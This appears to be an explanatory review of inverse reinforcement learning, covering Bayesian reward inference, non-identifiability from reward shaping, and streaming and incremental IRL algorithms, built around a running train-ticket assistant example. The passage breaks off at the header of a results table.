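# Learning a Person's Reward Function from Ongoing Behaviour: Tractability and Accuracy in Long-Running Deployments

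## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a long deployment adds

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. It represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and infers that function from the person's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. That works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it works badly for scrambling an egg, because it is unclear what numbers the designer should write. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes the egg example from earlier work on robots.

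A system could also skip the reward and copy the behaviour, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the reward as the more general thing to learn. The usual reason, given by Arora and Doshi (2021) in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies. If the timetable changes, a system that has only copied someone's habit of taking the 8:15 train can't tell which train they would choose instead, but an estimate of how they trade money against time still applies. The largest published application of reward learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

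Most IRL methods learn once, from a finished dataset. An assistant in daily use could keep learning for months, revising its estimate after every choice it observes. How the inference is done determines whether this takes little computation and whether the estimate becomes more accurate over time.

### Decisions, policies and horizons

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices whose effects unfold over time. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

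A policy is a rule that says how likely each action is in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …, averaged over what might happen.

A related quantity, Q(s, a; r), is the value of taking action a now and choosing as well as possible from then on, if the reward function is r:

Q(s, a; r) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′; r)

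The sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the person looks when choosing. Some models sum rewards over a fixed number of steps, H. Others sum them forever, and γ sets the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the person plans roughly as if ten steps mattered. The horizon affects what an action implies about the person's reward. Suppose every fast train ticket earned points towards a free trip. A traveller who cares only about money might buy fast tickets if they look a year ahead, but not if they look no further than today.

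Deployment length is the number of actions or rounds over which the system observes the person. It is separate from how far ahead the person plans. A system might watch ten thousand purchases by someone who considers only the current one, or a single game by a chess player who looks twelve moves ahead.

### From choices to a belief

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Economists had already been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade, work that Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's choice models of 1973 and Rust's own of 1987. In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy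 is optimal. This set is large, and it includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. They therefore derived three algorithms for choosing among the reward functions, two for when the whole policy is available and one for a finite set of observed trajectories. Their heuristic was to prefer the reward that most separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

That approach returns a single answer and takes the observed behaviour to be optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed both. Their method outputs a belief, a probability for each candidate reward function, and their human model, the assumed link from reward to action, allows mistakes. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but not certain:

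P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a; r)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; r))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions available in s. Researchers call a person who fits this formula Boltzmann-rational, after the physics distribution of the same form. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β = 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the formula approaches perfect optimisation (Hadfield-Menell, 2021, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*).

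Bayes' rule turns this into an update. After observing actions a₁ to aₜ in states s₁ to sₜ,

belief(r | observations) ∝ belief(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, r)

where ∝ means "proportional to": the system divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.

A travel assistant watches someone choose between a cheap ticket and a fast one, and considers two reward functions. The price-minded reward function assigns 2 to the cheap ticket and 1 to the fast one, and the time-minded one reverses these values. No choice affects later trips, so Q equals the reward. With β = 1, a price-minded traveller buys the cheap ticket with probability e²/(e² + e¹), about 0.73, and a time-minded traveller does so with probability 0.27. If the assistant starts by giving each reward function probability 0.5, seeing one cheap purchase raises its probability for the price-minded one to 0.73.

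Each further cheap purchase multiplies the odds in favour of "price-minded" by e, about 2.7, and each fast purchase divides them by the same factor. Seven cheap choices out of ten give a net count of four, so the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the probability that the traveller is price-minded is 0.98. Under the model, a price-minded traveller would make about seven cheap choices in ten anyway, so the three fast tickets don't suggest that anything is wrong.

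In the third founding paper, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assigned probabilities to whole plans instead of single actions, with higher-reward plans exponentially more likely. They chose this distribution because it matches the features of the observed behaviour, such as miles of motorway driven, while assuming as little else as possible. In their example, three equally good routes connect two points, and two of the routes share their opening stretch. Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action formula gives the route with its own opening a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Later writers use "Boltzmann-rational" for both models, which give the same probabilities for a one-step choice like the ticket.

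Rawat and Rust show that the economists' models lead to the same formula from a different assumption. In these models, the person optimises exactly but uses information that the observer lacks, so the behaviour only looks random from outside. For example, a price-minded traveller who buys a fast ticket may have had a meeting that morning that the observer didn't know about. Although the formula is the same, the difference matters for an assistant trying to help, which should correct a mistake but leave a sensible response to a meeting alone.

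### Regret, and three measures of accuracy

For a system that acts while it learns, the usual summary of performance is regret, the total value lost over all rounds so far compared with a stated benchmark:

Regret(T) = Σ (value of the benchmark in round t − value obtained in round t), for t = 1 to T

Suppose the assistant buys tickets for a traveller who cares about price, and its regret is measured against the best ticket on each trip. Every fast ticket then adds 1 to its regret. An assistant that errs only on the first two trips has a regret of 2 after ten trips and after a thousand. One that errs on every tenth trip has a regret of 100 after a thousand. Theorists therefore look for regret that grows more slowly than T, the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

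Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define regret against the best single reward estimate in hindsight. The cumulative loss mainly measures how improbable the estimates made the person's actions. Low regret therefore means good predictions, but it does not by itself mean that anyone got the right result, such as the right ticket.

Predicting actions is the easiest kind of accuracy to measure, because the system can hold back some of the data for testing. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, about 13,000 trips before filtering. They trained a model on a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the rest from origin and destination. On average, 79% of a trip's distance matched the predicted route, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show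 whether the inferred reward function is the drivers' own. Predictions can also be wrong when the inference is perfect. Even if an assistant had correctly inferred with certainty that the traveller was price-minded, it would predict the next ticket correctly only 73% of the time.

Acting well on an inferred reward is often easier than identifying the true one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system should plan for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probability, to minimise its expected loss. After a single cheap purchase, the assistant's average reward is 1.73 for the cheap ticket and 1.27 for the fast one. It buys the cheap ticket, which is right for a price-minded traveller, even though it still gives the wrong reward function a 27% chance of being correct. The standard measure of how well a system acts, which Arora and Doshi call inverse learning error, compares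 the value of the person's policy with that of the learned policy, both scored on the true reward. Because this requires knowing the true reward, the measure is mostly useful in simulations.

Recovering the reward itself is the most demanding of the three and the hardest to score. Arora and Doshi point out that comparing reward values directly can mislead, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to each doesn't change the best policy. Two rewards that differ in only a few states can also produce very different behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir could measure the distance to the true reward because they had generated it themselves. They drew random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect agents, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and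 Russell's and produced a policy with higher value.

The reward itself matters because the system may face situations it has not yet met. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, observe that some environments amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one, so good performance in one environment does not guarantee good performance in another. They therefore analyse the error in the reward's parameters directly. This would be excessive for a system that will only ever choose between the same two tickets, but it matters a good deal if the railway adds a night train next year.

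### What changes when the watching goes on

In a long deployment, the data arrive as a stream. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning as a series of sessions, each of which revises the previous estimate using the behaviour observed since. They intended this for applications where observations keep accumulating but there is no time to rerun the whole inference.

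Some researchers use "online IRL" to mean revising the reward estimate after each new action. "Streaming inference" is a clearer name, because other researchers use "online" differently. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023), an "online" learner can explore the environment and query the expert's policy, while an "offline" learner has only recorded data. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) uses "online" for a learner that has a fixed set of demonstrations and explores to find out how the environment works. In that setting, the human data may all have been collected before learning began. The number of samples such a learner needs includes its own exploration, so a theorem about that number does not directly show how long an assistant must watch a person.

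Each revision also has a deadline. In the ticket example, the assistant only has to keep one number, the count of cheap tickets minus the count of fast ones. In a larger problem, the likelihood formula requires Q, which means solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell says the naive version, which replans for a wide range of candidates, is often unacceptably slow. Liu and Zhu require the update to finish before the next action arrives. One of their motivating cases is a gunman moving through a building, whose intentions rescuers need to infer before he reaches the people hiding there. Instead of fully solving for the reward or the policy, their algorithm makes one small adjustment to each per observation.

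Over a long deployment, the person will also meet states that the early data did not cover, such as the night train, and the system has to extrapolate to them. Arora and Doshi treat this extrapolation as one of the main challenges of IRL even for fixed datasets, which usually cover only part of the state space.

The person may also change over time. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the policy they observe does not vary with time, which lets them multiply the probabilities together. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that even several earlier methods built to allow for human uncertainty and error assume a fixed human policy. In the ticket example, because multiplication ignores order, seven cheap tickets followed by three fast ones give a belief of 0.98 in "price-minded", the same as if the fast tickets had been scattered among the others. If the traveller got a better-paid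 job after the seventh trip and now prefers speed, the assistant is confidently wrong, and at this rate it needs four more fast purchases to get back to an even belief.

Finally, an assistant that acts on its belief affects what it sees next. Suppose it starts listing the cheap ticket first, and four travellers in five take the top ticket regardless of what they care about. A cheap purchase then carries almost no information about the traveller's preferences, but an assistant using the old formula still multiplies the odds that the traveller is price-minded by 2.7 each time. Eight cheap purchases out of ten would move it from an even belief to 0.998, whether the traveller was price-minded or time-minded. If the assistant buys the cheap ticket without asking, it sees no further choices. One response is to model the exchange as an assistance game, in which human and assistant share a reward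 function that only the human knows, so the human's actions can also inform the assistant.

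## What behaviour cannot reveal, however long it is watched

In the ticket example, the assistant's belief settled quickly because the price-minded and time-minded reward functions predicted different purchases. But if two reward functions give every action the same probability, each observation multiplies both of their probabilities by the same number, so their relative odds stay as they were in the assistant's starting belief, however many trips it observes. Under most human models, the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not single it out.

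### Two reward functions, one policy

Suppose a commuter can take a direct train to the office, or a local train to a junction and an onward train from there. The commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Here are two reward functions the commuter might have:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct train | 5 | 5 |
| Local train | 2 | 11 |
| Onward train | 4 | −6 |
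| Value of going via the junction | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | 11 + 0.9 × (−6) = 5.6 |

Under Reward A, the commuter mildly enjoys both legs of the longer route via the junction. Under Reward B, they love the local train and hate the onward train. Either way, the junction route is worth 5.6 and the direct train 5, so the commuter goes via the junction on about 65% of days. A year of observation gives the assistant a more precise estimate of that 65%, but no evidence for one reward function over the other.

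Reward B comes from Reward A by potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at the end of the trip, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E averages over the possible next states. Added up along any course of action, the extra terms cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every course of action from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, and Q(s, a; r′) = Q(s, a; r) − Φ(s). The factor exp(−βΦ(s)) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and cancels. Reward B uses Φ = 10 at the junction and 0 elsewhere. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping also leaves optimal policies unchanged.

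### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour. For a person who acts optimally, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all the rewards under which no other policy would have earned more. For a Boltzmann-rational person, it is all the rewards that produce the observed choice probabilities. The commuter's set includes a reward function for every value of Φ at the junction, from strongly liking the onward train to strongly disliking it.

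Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole set for an entropy-regularised agent. Such an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping its choices varied. Its choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form with β = 1/λ, except that Q also counts future bonuses. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a value to each state. Exactly one reward function produces that policy with those values:

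r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Whatever values v the observer picks for the states, the formula returns a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. For the commuter, setting the junction's value to 4 gives Reward A, and setting it to −6 gives Reward B.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the choice probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state's value.

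One permitted choice is v = 0 everywhere. The reward is then λ log π(a | s), and the commuter takes each train only for its immediate reward. Behaviour in a single environment is therefore always compatible with someone who never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume that the person doesn't look ahead.

Their theorem assumes the policy is known exactly, which is the most that endless observation could provide. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, and adds that the reward can vary freely wherever the person's policy never leads. A longer deployment can reduce this second ambiguity if the person eventually goes somewhere new, but it cannot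 reduce the ambiguity from shaping.

### Why variety counts for more than length

Suppose the railway reroutes the local train to run straight to the office, and the reward for boarding it stays the same. The local train is now worth 2 under Reward A and 11 under Reward B, against 5 for the direct train. A commuter with Reward A takes the direct train on 95% of days, and one with Reward B on fewer than 0.3%. Watching ten thousand mornings before the change would not have shifted the odds between the two rewards, but seeing the commuter take the direct train on the first morning after it multiplies the odds in favour of Reward A by about 385.

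Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward function in two settings with suitably different dynamics or discount factors, only one reward fits both, up to an added constant. The settings differ enough if, roughly, no shaping of the reward in one has the same effect as a shaping in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that when two shapings do match, the data cannot separate the candidate rewards.

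They illustrated the theorem on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy of an agent with γ = 0.95, their method found rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent with the same reward and γ = 0.25, all six runs, each from a different starting point, recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth the size of the earlier ones.

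A second discount factor is easy to supply in a simulation, but an assistant can't change how patient a commuter is, so changes in the environment, such as new timetables and closed lines, are a more realistic source of variety. The theorem also requires the observer to know the dynamics, the discount factors and λ, and the reward to stay the same while the setting changes. The reward is less certain to stay the same over a long deployment.

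A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. On the last step, the person considers only the immediate reward and the final payoff. One step earlier, they also consider their next choice. Cao and colleagues proved that how choices change as the deadline approaches can determine a fixed reward up to a constant, if the observer knows the final payoff. The environment must also let the person reach every state by a common time and divide their time among the states in enough different ways. The observer needs many separate runs up to the deadline, because one endless run contains no such changes. The information comes from the person's planning horizon, and a longer deployment only makes the estimates more precise.

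The observer still needs precise estimates of the person's policies, especially if the two settings are nearly alike, because small errors in those estimates then become large errors in the inferred reward. Longer observation helps, but a second setting that differs more from the first may help more.

Some settings are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Learning in one yields a reward that works in both, while learning only in the other leaves a larger feasible set, which includes rewards that fail in the first. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that when data from several imperfect people are combined, each new person either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new person's behaviour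 is only slightly suboptimal and they spend enough time on states and actions that nobody had tried before.

An assistant may not need to identify a person's reward function fully. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee a reward that transfers to new ones, even when the data do not fully identify that reward.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the commuter's assistant will only ever choose between the two existing routes, it doesn't matter whether it has learned Reward A or Reward B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, which is that ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result.

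In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply the test to the main models of human behaviour. They let the reward depend on the outcome s′ as well as on the state and action. This allows another kind of ambiguity, called redistribution, in which reward moves between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Suppose a train is late half the time. A commuter who gets a reward of 4 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late has the same average reward as one with those values reversed, so both behave identically.

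For Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised people, shaping and redistribution account for all the ambiguity. This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learning took place, because every feasible reward ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward.

The set of reward functions that fit the data is larger if the person always acts optimally, because any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal also fits. These reward functions have the same best policies but can rank the other policies differently, except in tiny problems and a few special cases. This matters if the best plan is unavailable and the assistant has to choose a second-best one. Noisy behaviour is more informative, because how often a person makes a mistake indicates how bad they consider it.

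These guarantees do not carry over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently the rewards rank policies. They proved that if the transition probabilities change at all, the feasible set contains rewards at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. For example, if the late train becomes punctual, boarding it is worth 4 to one commuter and 0 to the other. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, provided the person's actions influence what happens next. With γ = 0.5, the junction route is worth 4 under Reward A and 8 under Reward B, so the direct train is the better choice under only one of them. Even a tiny change is enough, because the feasible set includes rewards containing arbitrarily large terms that cancel out only under the original conditions.

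This is a worst case that includes implausible rewards, such as a commuter enjoying being late. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible and the theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies, although shaping can still cause problems, as in the example of the rerouted train. The true reward may also be easier to learn if true rewards tend to be simple and the learning algorithm favours simple ones.

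Asking questions can reveal more than watching. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, down to single steps, would determine the reward of every possible step. A commuter with Reward A would rather ride the onward train than do nothing, and one with Reward B would not, so the assistant could tell them apart by asking about that leg alone. The proof assumes that the noise in the answers is exactly Boltzmann. From error-free answers, the assistant would learn only how the person ranks the options, not how strongly they prefer one to another.

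### When the way of planning is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer both the model and the reward. They call the link from reward to behaviour a planner, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy if the planner turns that reward into that policy.

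Every reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed policy, because the planner could ignore the reward. In a less trivial case from the ticket example, a price-minded traveller with β = 1 buys the cheap ticket with probability 0.73, and so does a time-minded traveller with β = −1, who tends to pick the ticket they like less.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Because the planner and reward together generate the person's policy, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy alone. Some absurd explanations come close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person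 does and 0 for everything else, so every action is what they want. Reversing both the planner and the reward in this second explanation gives a third, in which the person always does what they want least.

A sensible explanation seems to need a longer program. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway people when deciding what to pay for something, and why this seems to affect them more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though only as a conjecture, that this makes the sensible explanation more complex than the absurd ones. Their result about reversal does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the correct planner and the correct reward gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

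Observing the person in varied environments can resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but it does not help here, because the observer in this argument already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help either. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy the assistant adopts, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

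### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

The most common choice is to fix the planner. Assuming that the traveller is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β rules out the reversed reward and leaves only ambiguities such as shaping, but the assumed planner may be wrong. Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which only limits how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour. A tight limit excludes people who always defeat their own purposes, but it does not exclude a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, so it needs to be combined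 with an assumption about the reward.

Assumptions about the reward can also replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough to determine it up to a constant, provided the person's actions link the states in the right way. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that are sparse (mostly zero) or have a low-rank structure. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes two conventions, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that select a single reward from the feasible set. If the true reward does not satisfy the chosen convention, the selected reward may fail when conditions change.

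Another approach is to learn the planner from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but an observer who could see whether she was considering the cards or Bob's manner could tell which motive she had. The observer would first need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and identifying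 those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

The argument most weakens the hope that a system could learn what people want from behaviour alone. It matters less for a ticket assistant whose designers assume that commuters generally prefer cheaper and faster trips, because they have already made a reasonable normative assumption.

### Whether there is one reward function to find

There may be no single reward function to recover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) opposes treating preferences as basic when describing people, learning about them, or deciding how an AI system should act. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as partly formed through interaction and as layered, with some more abstract or longer-term than others, so it is unclear which layer a system should treat as authoritative.

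Suppose a commuter buys the fast ticket most mornings, and every Sunday sets a travel budget that those purchases exceed. Fitting a reward function to the purchases makes the budget look like a mistake, and fitting it to the budget does the reverse. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, behaviour alone doesn't determine which is the mistake. There may also be preferences that no reward function can express, and Skalse and Abate cite natural preference structures from their own earlier work as examples.

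The best reply is that a reward function can usefully summarise someone's choices in a limited setting, even if nothing in their mind corresponds to it. Skalse and colleagues proposed a test for ambiguous data that can be extended to cover this objection. If the same ticket ranks highest under the reward fitted to the purchases and the one fitted to the budget, the assistant can buy it without deciding which reward is the commuter's real preference. The two rewards will agree when a cheap train is also the fastest. If the commuter asks whether to buy an expensive annual pass for the fast line, the two rewards will probably disagree, and watching more ticket purchases will not settle which one should count.

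## Updating the estimate as each action arrives

The ticket assistant compares only two reward functions, so it can keep a probability for each. Most reward functions have many parameters, and no system could list every combination of their values. Streaming methods therefore usually keep a single estimate of the parameters, θ, and adjust it a little after each action. The parameters may be weights on features such as price and travel time, or the weights of a neural network.

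The usual adjustment is a gradient step. The gradient is the direction of change in θ that most quickly raises some quantity, here the log probability of what the person just did:

θ_new = θ_old + α × gradient of log P(action | state, θ_old)

The step size α scales how far θ moves after each action. Suppose θ is how much more a traveller values the cheap ticket than the fast one, and the traveller is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The gradient is 1 − P(cheap) when the traveller buys the cheap ticket and −P(cheap) when they buy the fast one. Starting from θ = 0, where each ticket has probability 0.5, one purchase of the cheap ticket with α = 0.1 raises θ to 0.05. If the traveller buys the cheap ticket 70% of the time, the upward and downward steps balance at about θ = 0.85, where P(cheap) = 0.7.

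This takes very little memory, but the assistant no longer tracks how uncertain it is. An estimate of 0.85 looks the same after a hundred purchases as after ten thousand.

### One gradient step per action

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, applied this idea to choices with long-term consequences. They designed their algorithm for long-term monitoring of human movement and for household robots, where storing every observation and repeatedly re-estimating the reward would be infeasible. It stores only the latest observation and the current parameters. It predicts the next action with the Boltzmann formula, observes the actual action, and takes one gradient step.

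The difficulty is that Q contains a maximum over future actions, and a maximum has no gradient where two actions tie. Li and Burdick replace it with a smooth approximation, such as

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/k) log(exp(k x₁) + … + exp(k xₙ))

For the commuter whose two routes are worth 5.6 and 5, this gives 6.04 at k = 1 and 5.6002 at k = 10. With the smooth version, repeated sweeps through the states yield the gradient of every Q value with respect to every parameter. This method is called Bellman gradient iteration, after the Bellman equation, which links a state's value to the values of the states that follow.

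Li and Burdick proved that the method converges close to a local optimum, meaning parameters that no small change would improve. Parameters far from that optimum may fit much better, so Li and Burdick run the algorithm from many random starting points and report the best candidate. They tested it on 150,000 simulated actions in each of two grid worlds, using 30 starting points. In one, simulated cars looked for the exit of a car park. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one rose as observations accumulated.

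Li and Burdick also simulated a cleaning robot that watched 5,000 movements of a person at home and cleaned the places the person seemed to prefer. With a neural-network reward, the robot used less energy than one that cleaned everywhere equally. But they assumed that dirt followed the same pattern as the person's reward, so the energy saving depends on that assumption as well as on the inference.

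The algorithm needs little memory, but after every observation it plans again over all states for each starting point, which takes a lot of computation in large problems.

### Learning in sessions

The reward estimate can be updated after every action or less often. Incremental IRL (I2RL), a framework by Arora and colleagues, updates the estimate after each session, which can cover a single action or several trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The framework also covers earlier methods, including one by Rhinehart and Kitani that predicts the activities of a person wearing a body camera and updates the reward each time the person reaches a goal.

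Arora and colleagues added a method of their own, based on maximum-entropy IRL. Because that model depends on past behaviour only through its average features, the system can discard old trajectories and keep a running average:

new average = (n_old × old average + n_new × session average) / (n_old + n_new)

Here n_old and n_new are the numbers of trajectories before and during the session. The search for new reward weights starts from the previous weights, which saves time.

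The method also works when the observer sees only part of the person's behaviour. It fills each gap by sampling what the person probably did, given the current reward estimate, and then re-estimates the reward from the completed trajectories. The system doesn't go back to correct these guesses, so the running average keeps those from early sessions, when the reward estimate was poorer.

Arora and colleagues proved that the likelihood of the behaviour never falls from one session to the next once the old data greatly outnumber the new. For fully observed behaviour, they also proved that the log-likelihood under the learned weights comes within ε of that under the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, where

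δ = 2K exp(−n ε² (1 − γ)² / (2K²))

K is the number of features and n is the number of trajectories so far. With six features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires about 3.9 million trajectories. This is a worst-case figure, and the method may do well with far fewer. The theorem compares only likelihoods, although Arora and colleagues describe it as bounding the error in the estimated reward. The commuter's Rewards A and B have the same likelihood, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

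In their test, a simulated robot watched two guards patrol a hallway and then tried to reach a goal without being seen. From its fixed position, it could observe the guards only part of the time. The incremental method was slightly less accurate than a batch method at first, but about equally accurate with more data and up to four times as fast. When the robot could see the guards all the time, it reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs using the incremental method, while the batch method never exceeded 40%.

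Speed explains part of the difference. The batch method ran out of time in more than half the runs when the robot saw little of the patrol. But with full visibility, it ran out of time in only 10% of runs, too few to account for a gap of 25 percentage points. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that other factors also mattered.

### Learning before a trajectory ends

A system that waits for complete trajectories may learn too late to help. Liu and Zhu designed their algorithm, MERIT-IRL, to learn from a single trajectory while it is still in progress. For the action aₜ that the person takes in state sₜ at time t, the loss is

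Lₜ(θ) = −γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + (λγᵗ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is large if the action was improbable under π_θ, the policy of an entropy-regularised agent with reward r_θ. The second penalises distance from θ̄, a prior estimate learned from related tasks, and λ sets how strong that penalty is. After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It improves its simulated policy by one step. It calculates Q for the current reward and policy, then makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q).
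2. It uses this policy to simulate two trajectories. One begins where the person began, and the other continues from the person's latest state and action.
3. It joins the second simulation to the person's actual behaviour so far, which gives a completed human trajectory to compare with the fully simulated one.
4. It changes θ to raise the reward of the completed human trajectory relative to the simulated one, and also moves θ towards θ̄.

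A simpler algorithm would compare the person's behaviour so far with a simulation of the same length. Suppose the commuter has just boarded the local train to the junction, while the simulated commuter took the direct train. The reward has one parameter for each train, and γ is 0.9. If we ignore the pull towards the prior, the simpler algorithm raises the parameter for the local train by α and lowers the one for the direct train by α. It treats the journey as ending with the local train, as if the commuter wanted that ride for its own sake. MERIT-IRL simulates the rest of the journey, including the onward train, so it also raises that train's parameter by 0.9α.

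The simulated ending is only a guess, but Liu and Zhu proved that if the policy were fully adapted to the current reward, the average update over many simulations would exactly follow the gradient of the loss on the actions so far. The simpler comparison gives a biased gradient because it leaves out the future.

The prior helps because one unfinished trajectory contains little data. Liu and Zhu learn it from tasks in the same environment whose experts have different rewards. For each task, they adapt the prior to one trajectory and measure how well the result predicts many others. They then choose the prior that makes these predictions best on average.

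### How soon it matched the expert

Liu and Zhu tested the algorithm on three simulated robots, each of which had to run at a target speed that the learner didn't know. They trained the prior on 50 tasks with other target speeds and tested it on ten new ones. They also simulated an investor who traded 30 stocks at their real 2021 prices and whose reward was profit minus a penalty for buying volatile stocks. The table shows how much true reward the learned policies earned after the learner had seen the whole trajectory.

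| | HalfCheetah robot | Walker robot | Hopper robot | Investor |
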